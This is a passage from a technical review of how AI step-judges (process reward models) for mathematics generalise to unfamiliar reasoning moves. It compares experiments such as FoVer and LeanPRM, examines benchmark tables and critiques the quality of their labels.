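| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

The link itself seems to matter. On a set of standard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. The average was 24.8% when the same pairs were placed side by side without a link, and 28.0% when the intermediate value was supplied. However, a chain of three uses the same type of link as a pair, so the test shows only that models can repeat a familiar connection.

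*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a more demanding test using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. All puzzles with the pattern $A/B + C$, along with its four-number variants, were removed from the training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce these patterns. It could already write them before training, but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them. Only this family of patterns was removed, so the model could still practise division and addition in other arrangements.

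Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, distinguish skills from routing, which is how one step's result reaches another. In their string-editing tasks, they withheld one skill or one type of routing from reinforcement learning. Practising combinations that used the missing part fixed the resulting loss in performance, but practising that part alone did not. Their theory guarantees success on a new combination only if training included each local connection it needs.

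Some of these failures may come from the training signal. Most of these solvers were rewarded only for a correct final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already has all the necessary operations and must learn which to use at each step. Training makes an operation more likely if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{operation chosen})}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{operation not chosen})} > 1.$$

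If the model is too weak to finish the solution after a correct step, this ratio can fall below 1, and training can settle on a wrong sequence. Human step labels avoid this problem because they directly mark whether each step is right, but rollout labels are still vulnerable to it, since the model that writes the continuations may also be too weak to finish.

### Skills missing from training

OMEGA's transformative test comes closer to a new kind of move. In one setting, the model practises finding polynomial roots by listing the possible fractions and trying them. It then gets the equation

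$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0,$$

which has no rational root. The intended trick is a substitution like the one in the quartic example. Setting $x = t - \frac{2}{t}$ gives $t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$.

Reinforcement learning barely helped with problems of this type, and accuracy was often 0% afterwards. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the practised method still worked on some easy variants. In another setting, on the rank of matrices, the model already solved 70% of the unconventional problems before training. Training raised its accuracy on the conventional problems by 56 points but lowered it on the unconventional ones by 30, apparently because practising one method had made the model worse at choosing another.

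Checking the substitution is much easier because it only takes expanding the brackets. OMEGA mistakenly describes the result in its solution as a quadratic in $t^2$, and routine algebra is enough to find that error too.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, separate new combinations from missing skills most cleanly. They generated biographies of fictional people, connected by 39 relations such as "spouse" and "business partner". A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. To answer it, the model has to combine facts it memorised in training with facts in the prompt. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on three sets of these combined questions:

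| Training | Chains of relations used in the combined training questions | New chains of practised relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recall and reading separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on all three types of question | 80% | 63% | 43% |

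Fine-tuning on combined questions alone worked well for new chains but failed on unpractised relations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new skills if the model has first learned the component ones. However, fine-tuning alone reached 43% on unpractised relations when its data included all three types of question (last row), which complicates this conclusion. Some practice on combined questions was still necessary. When the team used reinforcement learning on the separate skills only, accuracy stayed at about 28% on all three test sets.

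Of these experiments, this one is designed most like the deletion test for judges. The researchers removed certain relations from every training question and then tested the model on those relations. The model had still learned from pretraining what a word like "advisor" meant, much as a judge's base model has already been trained on text about case splits.

Another of their results may be more relevant to judges. When the prompt contained all the necessary facts, a model fine-tuned on only 2,651 questions scored 99% on familiar chains, 96% on new chains and 70% on unpractised relations. When the model had to recall the facts from memory, the scores were 94%, 82% and 4%. Checking a written solution is more like the first task, because the judge can read the solution. If judging follows the same pattern, new combinations of skills would reduce a judge's accuracy only slightly, while missing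 skills would reduce it noticeably more but not make the judge useless.

In an appendix, He and colleagues also test an algorithm task that requires a skill missing from training. They trained a model to build binary search trees, which sort single numbers, and tested it on a version for points in a plane. This version requires the extra skill of splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The model improved only slightly on the new task, and training directly on that task helped far more. Gains were also modest when the team rewrote familiar tasks as stories about clinic appointments or space travel, because the model had to find the familiar problem inside the story before solving it.

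### Local and non-local checks

There is a good argument that judges should handle new combinations of skills better than solvers do, because checking a step often requires only that step and the few earlier lines it uses. For example, a judge can check that $y^2 - 4y + 3 = 0$ becomes $(y-1)(y-3) = 0$ without knowing whether the equation came from geometry or number theory. If every step in a solution can be checked this way, putting familiar steps in a new order gives the judge nothing new to assess.

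An adapted version of He and colleagues' bound makes this precise. Let $c$ now stand for a step together with the lines it uses, and $\varepsilon$ for the judge's error rate on its training distribution. If the judge's verdict depends only on $c$, the expected number of wrong verdicts in a solution of $T$ steps is at most $C_T\,\varepsilon$. Reordering familiar steps leaves $C_T$ unchanged, as long as each step uses the same lines as before. A judge also has an advantage over a solver that the bound doesn't capture, because a judge's mistake about step 3 doesn't change the text of step 4, whereas a solver that makes a mistake at step 3 has to continue from a wrong result.

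Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results give this argument some support. They found that models often make errors in proofs that they reject when shown the same inference in isolation. But a standard step judge reads the whole solution so far, so irrelevant earlier text may change its verdict on a familiar step, even when the mathematics needed to check that step is local.

The argument also fails for moves whose validity depends on something that no line states. Suppose a solver wants to prove that, for all positive $a$, $b$ and $c$,

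$$a^2b + b^2c + c^2a \ge ab^2 + bc^2 + ca^2.$$

The left side minus the right equals $(a-b)(b-c)(a-c)$. The solver writes "without loss of generality, $a \ge b \ge c$", notes that all three factors are then at least zero, and concludes that the claim holds. The algebra is correct, but the claim is false for $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=3$, where the left side is 23 and the right side is 25. The solver may assume this order only if swapping any two letters leaves the claim unchanged, and here swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses the inequality. The solver never states this condition, so a judge has to know to check it.

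Substitutions can hide a similar condition. Changing a sign in OMEGA's trick gives $x = t + \frac{2}{t}$, which turns $x^5 - 10x^3 + 20x = 0$ into $t^5 + \frac{32}{t^5} = 0$, or $t^{10} = -32$. The original equation has five real roots, including $x = 0$, but a solver might conclude that it has none because no real $t$ satisfies the new one. Real values of $t$ give only $|x| \ge 2\sqrt{2}$, and all five roots are smaller than that in absolute value. The original substitution, $x = t - \frac{2}{t}$, can produce every real $x$, so it loses no roots. A judge that checks only the algebra would accept the solutions from both substitutions.

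The same difficulty arises when a proof must cover every case or satisfy the hypotheses of a lemma, as in the quartic example. Checking these conditions may take only simple mathematics. The original substitution requires that $t^2 - xt - 2 = 0$ always have a real solution $t$, which it does because its discriminant is $x^2 + 8 > 0$. A judge trained on algebra could probably verify this if asked, but it may never have learned from its labels to check without being asked.

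Of the three kinds of novelty, a familiar move applied to new content therefore looks the least worrying for a judge, at least when the new material isn't much harder. New combinations look less worrying than the solver experiments suggest, because much of the solvers' trouble is with choosing steps and staying correct over a long sequence. Judges may still struggle when a step combines results from distant parts of a solution, since they also have to find those results and work out how they fit. New kinds of move remain the most worrying, particularly when they depend on an unstated condition. If a judge doesn't check for that condition, the likely error is a false acceptance, because every line it does check can be correct.

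## Training experiments that change the kind of derivation

Several groups have trained a judge on one kind of material and tested it on another. These studies give more direct evidence about judges than the solver experiments do, because they vary the judge's own training labels. The deletion test would be stronger evidence because it would remove only one kind of move from the labels. These studies change the task, the difficulty or the whole language of the solutions, so many moves change at once, and some appear in both the training and test material.

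### Two early experiments

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) used five puzzle tasks that have few kinds of reasoning step in common: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change hands, working out an order from clues, doing arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote step-by-step solutions, and people (or, for the brackets, mostly a program) marked the first mistake in each. The team then trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they gave Unicorn three examples and asked it to locate the mistake. The table shows how often each model named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake. The last column gives the better result from two ways of prompting Unicorn one step at a time.

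| Task left out of training | Otter, trained on the other four | Unicorn, whole solution at once | Unicorn, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| Tracking objects | 38% | 18% | 56% |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Arithmetic | 26% | 22% | 24% |
| Brackets | 34% | 11% | 18% |

In the main comparison, which used whole-solution prompting, the small trained model, Otter, did better than Unicorn on four of the five tasks. With step-by-step prompting, Otter did better on only three, and Unicorn scored much higher on the other two. There is no score for Otter before training, so it's unclear how much of its performance came from training. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with recognising mistakes. In the four tasks with human labels, 79% to 98% of the solutions contain a mistake, so a model trained on any of these tasks can learn that "no mistake"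 is usually the wrong answer.

This design withholds more than most later ones, since none of the training labels come from the fifth task. But it lacks a second judge trained with that task included, which would show how much leaving it out hurt performance.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) held out harder problems instead. MATH grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. The team trained judges on PRM800K labels for levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. In one test, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the team selected the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score from the judge. This was more accurate than selecting the most common answer, and the improvement was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

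The team also used the judge to train a solver. A solver trained by reinforcement learning on easy problems, with a reward for correct final answers, got 14.1% of the hard test problems right. Adding the judge's step scores, and letting the solver practise on hard problems without an answer key, raised this to 14.9%. With rollout labels from Math-Shepherd in place of human ones, the figures were 15.3% and 16.0%. The test has about 260 hard problems, so each gain is about two problems. The solvers trained with the judge had a larger lead over solvers that practised on all levels with the answer key for all of them, which got 10.7% and 13.4% of the hard problems right.

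Sun and colleagues chose to measure judges by the answers they helped select, and did not report step accuracy on the hard problems separately. In their breakdown by subject, the judges helped most in algebra and precalculus, and least in counting and probability, where a solution often depends on covering every case exactly once. This fits the worry that judges may miss conditions that no line of a solution states. However, a solver that is weak at counting could also produce this pattern, because a judge can't select a right answer that the solver never wrote.

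Difficulty is also a poor measure of whether a problem requires new kinds of reasoning, since a level 2 problem can require a case split and a level 5 problem can be one long piece of algebra. So this experiment mostly tests judges on familiar kinds of reasoning, applied to harder content and in longer combinations.

A parallel study of solvers offers a useful measure and a deflationary explanation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

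$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, with no training, and after training on hard questions. Across four question-answering datasets, the result was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data draws out knowledge and skills that a model already has from pretraining. If the same is true of judges, their success on hard problems may come mostly from pretraining rather than from what the step labels taught them.

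### FoVer: labels from formal logic and simple proofs

The FoVer project went further and removed almost all ordinary mathematical prose from the labelled training steps. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small open models write solutions in formal notation, then used formal checkers (programs that verify such notation by fixed rules) to label each step. The checker Z3 labelled half of the 40,000 steps, which are deductions in first-order logic, such as deriving "not B" from a numbered list of facts. The checker Isabelle labelled the other half, which come from proofs that a proposed answer to a grade-school word problem is right. Half of all the steps are wrong.

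The team trained two models on this data as scoring judges and tested them on ProcessBench, whose solutions are in ordinary language. AUROC, the chance that a correct step outranks a wrong one, rose on every subset:

| Judge | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FoVer | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
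| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, FoVer | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

These gains are large for judges trained on symbols and tested on prose. They are about as large on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, as on grade-school problems, even though the word problems in the training data were at grade-school level. AUROC uses no cut-off, so the gains can't come from a judge becoming stricter or more lenient overall.

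But the comparison is with untrained models. Each judge's score is the probability it assigns to the word "correct" as against "incorrect", and this may poorly reflect the judgement of a model that was never trained on the format. Some of the ten points may therefore come from learning the format rather than from judging steps more accurately. The ProcessBench comparison includes no judge trained on other step labels, which would also have learned the format.

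Selecting the best of seven solutions improved less. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama judge and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen judge. On two logic benchmarks, it rose by about two points with each judge. Some individual results fell, such as MATH with Llama (54.4% to 53.6%) and the olympiad qualifier AIME with Qwen (12.4% to 12.0%).

Kamoi and colleagues also tested the judges on two kinds of task very different from the training data. These were natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and three puzzle tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The Llama judge raised the average from 47.8% to 55.6% on inference and from 74.0% to 80.0% on the puzzles. The Qwen judge left inference unchanged at 58.4% and raised the puzzles from 69.7% to 70.7%, with no statistically significant gain on any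 single benchmark. The evidence that FoVer's training generalises across tasks therefore comes mostly from the Llama judge.

The team's ablation comes closer to the deletion test, because it removes one half of the training data at a time. All the judges here are based on Llama:

| Training labels | Grade-school mathematics | LogicNLI (logic in ordinary language) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 39.2% |
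| Formal logic only | 86.8% | 46.0% |
| Word-problem proofs only | 90.4% | 44.0% |
| Both | 88.4% | 41.2% |

A judge trained only on mathematics labels selected better formal logic solutions than the untrained model did, and better ones than the judge trained on both subjects. Training on logic alone didn't help with grade-school mathematics. These results don't establish that transfer runs only one way. Each score comes from a sample of 250 questions, so one point is two or three questions, and only the gain on logic questions from training on logic labels is statistically significant. The mathematics and logic data also differ in much more than the kinds of reasoning steps they contain.

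To keep the labelling simple, FoVer leaves out of its logic data every problem whose proof makes a temporary assumption, as a proof by contradiction does. Its labelling method checks each step on its own and takes the earlier steps as given, so it can't catch an assumption that the solver never discharges. In the paper's example, a solution assumes A, notes that A is the hypothesis, and declares the hypothesis proved, yet no single step looks wrong. FoVer's logic labels therefore don't cover this flaw, so testing a FoVer-trained judge on proofs by contradiction would be informative. The paper reports no such test, and a proper one would also need a second judge trained with those proofs included.

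Formal labels can also make a judge too strict. In one solution, the solver divides 245 by 45 and writes 5.44 for 5.444..., which is harmless because the problem asks only for a whole number in a range. The untrained Llama model gave this step a score of 1.00, while the FoVer judge gave it 0.68. Formal notation has no convention for harmless rounding, so the training data did not teach the judge to accept it.

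Kamoi and colleagues have a theory of why the training transfers at all. Earlier attempts to train solvers on symbolic logic had limited success, partly because a solver that learns to write symbols may also write them when answering ordinary questions. A judge outputs "correct" or "incorrect" in either case, so training on symbols disrupts its output less. This is a reason to expect judges to transfer better than solvers, but it concerns the form of the output and doesn't show which kinds of reasoning steps a judge can assess.

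### LeanPRM: prose with Lean labels

FoVer's judges were trained on formal steps and then applied to informal ones. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) removed that gap by attaching formal labels to proofs written in prose. It started from about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly competition-style problems in algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, giving each step as both an ordinary sentence and a command for Lean, a formal checker. The model got one attempt and never saw Lean's response, so it made its mistakes while trying to write a correct proof.

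Lean then ran the commands in order. If all of them worked and the prose matched them, every step was labelled correct. Otherwise, the steps before the first failure were labelled correct, and the failing step and all later steps were labelled incorrect. A second model call used Lean's error message to determine whether the mathematics or only the code was wrong, and could repair pure syntax errors once. The judge trains only on the sentences and labels, not on the Lean commands.

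One training proof shows how this works for a wrong construction. The theorem states that for every $k \ge 2$ and every bound $N$, some $n > N$ divides the sum of the $k$th powers of its own divisors. The model proposed $n = 1$, which can't exceed every bound. Lean accepted this step because naming a candidate is not an error. The proof failed two steps later, where it needed $1 > N$. The next step, that 1 divides 1, is true but is also labeled "incorrect" because it comes after a failure. So the labels mark where a proof first fails, which may be later than the choice that caused the failure.

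The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contain an error, and about 152,000 labelled steps. The team sorted the errors into classes. Six are mathematical:

- claims that nothing earlier in the proof supports ("unjustified assumptions")
- inequalities that point the wrong way or lack a justification ("invalid inequality bounds")
- examples or constructions that don't do what the theorem requires
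- cases or side conditions that the proof leaves out
- false algebra
- mistakes about remainders or divisibility

The other four classes, such as applying a library theorem in a form Lean doesn't accept, mostly describe trouble with the code.

To check the labels, the team had Claude Opus 5 read proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found an error in only 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team also audited individual steps that Lean had rejected. In the four code-related classes, Opus 5 judged between 77% and 93% of the steps to be sound, so the team dropped every proof whose first failure fell in one of those classes.

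In the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, Opus 5 also audited a sample and judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each. Both classes stayed in the data and make up roughly half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If Opus 5 was right, a substantial share of the negative labels in LeanPRM fall on valid mathematics that Lean did not accept. The team agrees that most of the steps Opus 5 judged sound are correct and failed for formal reasons. They did not audit missing cases or wrong constructions separately. The classes are also not always right. The second model filed the proof with $n = 1$ under "invalid inequality bound", although it is clearly a wrong construction.

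### The comparison at equal training budget

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a reasoning judge on LeanPRM. They trained a second copy in the same way on PRM800K, after converting its human labels to the same format. A third copy practised solving problems instead. Each got 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with 64 examples per round. For the two judges, the reward was

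$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{overall verdict right}]$$

For a flawed proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A judge that gives every step the same label scores zero on this part, unless the first step is wrong. If the last two steps of a proof are incorrect and the judge flags only the final one, the shares are 1 and 1/2, and $r = 0.65$.

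The team tested all the models on 200 held-out proofs of its own (LeanPRM-Bench) and on four outside benchmarks: ProcessBench; Hard2Verify; PRMBench, which tests for particular weaknesses of step judges; and IMO-GradingBench, which contains human-graded proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The columns use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

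| Qwen3-4B after | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Training on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Training on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Practice at solving | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

The Lean-labelled judge does better on four benchmarks and clearly worse on ProcessBench. We can quantify this unevenness with the measure from Hase and colleagues by treating each judge as the specialist on its own kind of material. On the proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, training on PRM800K's human-labelled short solutions gives 12.1 of the 26.5 points that training on LeanPRM gives, or 46%. On the short solutions in ProcessBench, training on LeanPRM's Lean-labelled proofs gives only 0.6 of the 8.7 points that training on PRM800K gives, or 7%.

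Two other runs had similar results. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 45.7 to 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench but stayed level on ProcessBench (79.5 before, 79.3 after). A separate 4-billion-parameter run with about three times as many updates, partly on earlier versions of the data, reached 79.0 on Hard2Verify and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, but its ProcessBench score fell to 72.6, below the untrained model's.

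The untrained model scores 37.1 on Hard2Verify, well below the 50 that blind guessing gets on that measure. The team counts an answer in the wrong format as an error, which probably explains much of the shortfall. The gains over the untrained model therefore reflect better formatting as well as better judgement. The comparison between the two trained judges is fairer, although the one trained on PRM800K had less practice at labelling long solutions because that dataset's solutions are short.

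On IMO-GradingBench, the PRM800K judge accepted about 79% of the proofs, although the human graders had given full marks to only about 30%. Together with its balanced accuracy of 57%, these figures imply that it accepted nearly nine in ten of the correct proofs but rejected only about a quarter of the flawed ones. Most of its errors were therefore false acceptances, as one would expect of a judge that misses unstated conditions.

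Training on LeanPRM made the judge better at this, but not enough to make it very useful for selecting proofs. Given 16 proofs to choose from, it picked a fully correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K judge and 32.4% for random choice.

### Practice at solving

The last row of the table shows a check on whether any mathematical training would make a better judge. Training the solver copy on NuminaMath problems, with a reward for correct answers, raised its accuracy on new problems of that kind from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a judge, it was no better than before on LeanPRM-Bench and slightly worse on the other four. So the two judges improved because they were trained to judge.

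*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found something similar when it had solvers assess their own solutions. As models got better at solving problems, they also got better at judging whether a final answer was right, but they could get worse at checking individual steps. The exception was a model trained to use tools over many turns, which checked steps better than models trained on other single skills, possibly because it had to track whether its earlier actions had worked.

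This leaves the question open for larger models. Kamoi and colleagues cite reports that big reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 judge mathematical steps well without being trained to. Such models have had far more than 500 rounds of practice, and may have learned to check their own work in the process. LeanPRM shows only that a short course of problem-solving improved the answers, but not the judgement, of a small model that could already reason at length.

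### Why the Lean-labelled judge did better on proofs

The audit makes it hard to accept, as it stands, the explanation that the labels are cleaner. Two large classes of the negative labels may be wrong 43% of the time, so the set isn't obviously cleaner than PRM800K, which the team did not audit the same way. If cleaner labels were the explanation, that would be convenient, since formal checkers can produce them without limit.

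The problem appears in a proof that the LeanPRM paper presents as a success for its judge. The proof concerns 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25. It sorts them by which of the nine primes below 25 occur to an odd power, which gives $2^9 = 512$ types. It then argues by induction that any $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs of matching type. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two must match, so one can set that pair aside and repeat. This is sound, because $1 + (n-2-512)/2 = (n-512)/2$. But the Lean version failed, so the label marks this step as an unjustified assumption.

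The actual gap is in the next step, which counts the pairs by counting the square roots of their products. Two pairs can share a root, as $2 \times 8 = 1 \times 16 = 4^2$ shows, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The longer-trained LeanPRM judge got credit for rejecting the induction, while two commercial models that objected to the step with the gap got none. A judge's score on LeanPRM-Bench therefore partly measures how well it predicts Lean's behaviour, and the outside benchmarks are better evidence.

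Similarity in style between the training and test material would explain the results on those benchmarks well. The judge trained on proofs did best on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which consist largely of proofs, and the judge trained on PRM800K did best on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions much like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the style, because they didn't train a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language model. That experiment would be cheap to run, and if such a judge did equally well, the advantage would come from the proofs rather than the labels.

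They attribute the loss on ProcessBench mainly to the benchmark's more lenient rule on missing justifications. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that isn't justified, even if the solution remains valid, so a judge trained on them should object too early by ProcessBench's standard. In the longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions where the judge objected too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints. The increase fits their explanation, but the training data also changed between the first two checkpoints, and nobody has checked whether the early objections point to real gaps.

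The same strictness may account for some of the wins. The PRM800K judge was far too lenient on olympiad proofs, so a judge that objected more readily could have scored higher there without being better at finding errors. Balanced accuracy can't distinguish greater strictness from better error detection, but FoVer's AUROC results don't have this weakness.

LeanPRM's conventions also treat the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, even if nothing is wrong with the step itself. One proof in the benchmark ends with "Let S denote the sum of all the $a_i$", so that sentence is labeled as an error. Every system except the longer-trained LeanPRM judge accepted all 19 steps of the proof. Detecting incomplete proofs is useful, but PRM800K's judge could hardly be expected to do so by marking a definition as incorrect.

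Coverage is the explanation that would matter most for unseen moves. LeanPRM's labels include wrong witnesses, missing side conditions and unproved claims, and a judge trained on many examples of these errors should get better at catching them. If coverage explains the wins, the gains should be largest in those classes. LeanPRM reports no accuracy by class for any judge, so this prediction is untested. Its appendix on misjudged proofs gives only examples, and they are mixed. In one, the longer-trained judge accepted a false algebraic identity that the PRM800K judge and every commercial model caught, although errors in routine algebra should be easy for any judge to catch.

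The team has released the error classes along with the benchmark, so anyone can do the calculation, but the result would be rough. There are 100 flawed proofs, and if the six classes were equally common, each would have about 17. An accuracy of 50% on 17 proofs has a margin of error of about 24 points.

Finally, training may mostly draw out what a judge already knows, a possibility that Hase and colleagues raise for solvers. Some of FoVer's results fit this explanation. Training on a quarter of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, and the gains extended to problems far harder than the training material. Stronger models also gained less. On one set of five benchmarks, FoVer's training raised best-of-7 accuracy by 5.5 points with a Llama 3.1 8B judge but by only 0.7 points with the newer Qwen3 4B, which started 11 points higher.

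If so, a judge could learn its task from simple derivations, then use what it learned in pretraining to assess moves that are missing from the labels but common in pretraining text, such as case splits. But this explanation doesn't account for the PRM800K judge's leniency, because a model pretrained on many proofs should have learned something about gaps in them. Perhaps training on labels that seldom mark omissions as errors teaches a judge to ignore them.

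### Holding out a single move

Judges clearly carry over some of what they learn from one kind of material to another, but how much depends on the model, the benchmark and the direction of transfer. For LeanPRM, the recovered share ranged from 46% down to 7%. None of these experiments held out a single reasoning move. Tyen and colleagues removed whole tasks, Sun and colleagues removed difficulty levels, and the other two projects changed both the kind of solution and the source of the labels at once. FoVer comes nearest because its training data lacks proofs by contradiction, but nobody tested the judge on them.

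The deletion test requires sorting steps by kind of move, and LeanPRM's method makes this easier. Each sentence comes with a Lean command, which often reveals the move. For example, `use` supplies a witness for an existence claim, `by_cases` splits a proof into cases, and `by_contra` begins a proof by contradiction. A program could find and remove most proofs that contain a given move, whether or not they contain an error. It would miss some moves, because a single command can hide a whole argument and the prose may mention a case split that Lean handles differently.

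The training sets with and without the move would also need to match in difficulty and in the proportion of flawed proofs. The gap-recovered measure would then suit the comparison well. Suppose the untrained model catches 30% of missing cases, a judge trained without labels for case splits catches 45%, and a judge trained with them catches 60%. The judge trained without them would have recovered half of the 30-point gap.

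## Accuracy by kind of step and kind of error

LeanPRM sorts its errors into classes but doesn't report any judge's accuracy on each class. Two earlier benchmarks, Socratic-PRMBench and PRMBench, break results down by kind of step or kind of error. Both evaluate judges that other groups had already trained, with nothing removed from the judges' labels, so these breakdowns are further from the deletion test than the training experiments are. They still show where judges fail, and comparing them gives some clues about why.

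### Six reasoning patterns

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, sort solution steps into six patterns:

- transformation, which restates the problem in another form
- decomposition, which breaks it into subproblems or sets out a plan
- regathering, which collects the relevant facts, definitions and principles
- deduction, which draws a conclusion from premises
- verification, which checks earlier steps and repairs them
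- integration, which combines earlier conclusions into a new one

Each pattern has two to six types of error, 20 in all. An incomplete decomposition, for example, leaves out an important subproblem or condition.

The team first fine-tuned a large model to tag every step it writes with one of these patterns, then had it solve problems from grade-school to olympiad level. They kept solutions that reached the right answer and in which GPT-4o found no wrong step. GPT-4o then rewrote each solution to introduce one specified type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.7% of the rewritten solutions as plausible and containing the intended type of error. Three people checked a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. The finished benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions.

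GPT-4o's instructions also required the error to lead to a wrong final answer. This excludes flaws that leave the answer right, like the missing case in the quartic, which may be harder to catch. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that a step judge's accuracy fell to 67.8% on solutions that reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. The judge recognised 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of missing steps.

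Li and colleagues measure judges by

$$\text{PRM-Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{neg}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1$$

where $F1_{\text{neg}}$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the judge flags). $F1$ is the same measure for correct steps. Take Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the judge that Zhang and colleagues trained on their filtered rollout labels. It accepts 90.8% of correct steps and flags 42.9% of wrong ones, and about 34 steps in 100 are wrong. It therefore flags about 15 wrong steps and 6 correct ones, which gives an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 53. Its $F1$ is 82, and the average is 68.

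That was the best score of any trained judge in the study. All five general-purpose models prompted to act as judges scored higher, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.7. The table shows the average score across each pattern's error types.

| Pattern | Average position of first error | Wrong steps per solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | step 1.5 | 4.2 of 8.5 | 60 | 65 |
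| Decomposition | step 3.0 | 3.3 of 8.7 | 57 | 65 |
| Regathering | step 3.1 | 2.9 of 8.6 | 59 | 67 |
| Verification | step 6.9 | 3.8 of 10.8 | 66 | 75 |
| Deduction | step 5.4 | 3.0 of 8.5 | 71 | 79 |
| Integration | step 7.2 | 2.0 of 8.5 | 79 | 81 |

### Substitutions, case splits and lemmas

The three weakest patterns correspond only loosely to substitutions, case splits and lemmas. Transformation mostly means rephrasing the question, and its first error comes at step 1.5 on average, usually in the opening restatement. The quartic's substitution $y = x + \frac{1}{x}$ might well be tagged "deduction", because the instructions for that tag include proposing an idea and carrying it out.

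Decomposition covers plans as well as case splits. In Li and colleagues' example, the plan for solving a differential equation omits using a given point to find the constant $C$. The judge marks the plan correct and flags only a wrong deduction three steps later. This omission resembles a missing case, since the problem is something the solver failed to write. But the Qwen judge scores higher on incomplete decompositions (62) than on unsound ones (58) or ones with a needless part (52).

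Regathering includes recalling a known theorem, and one of its error types is using a definition that doesn't suit the problem. The Qwen judge scores 58 on this error type, which is close to citing a lemma that doesn't apply. A lemma that the solver states and proves itself would probably count as deduction. Of the six patterns, verification is the closest to self-correction. None of the six isolates the kind of single move that a deletion test would remove.

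### Rarity and its rivals

Li and colleagues suggest that judges do badly on patterns such as decomposition because these are rare in the training data, which is mostly deduction. If so, the benchmark would be evidence that judges do worse on kinds of reasoning they rarely saw in training. But the team didn't count the patterns in any training set. They also describe the Qwen judge as trained on PRM800K, whereas *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists it as trained on about 1.5 million automatically labelled samples. Counting patterns in PRM800K would therefore not explain this judge's scores.

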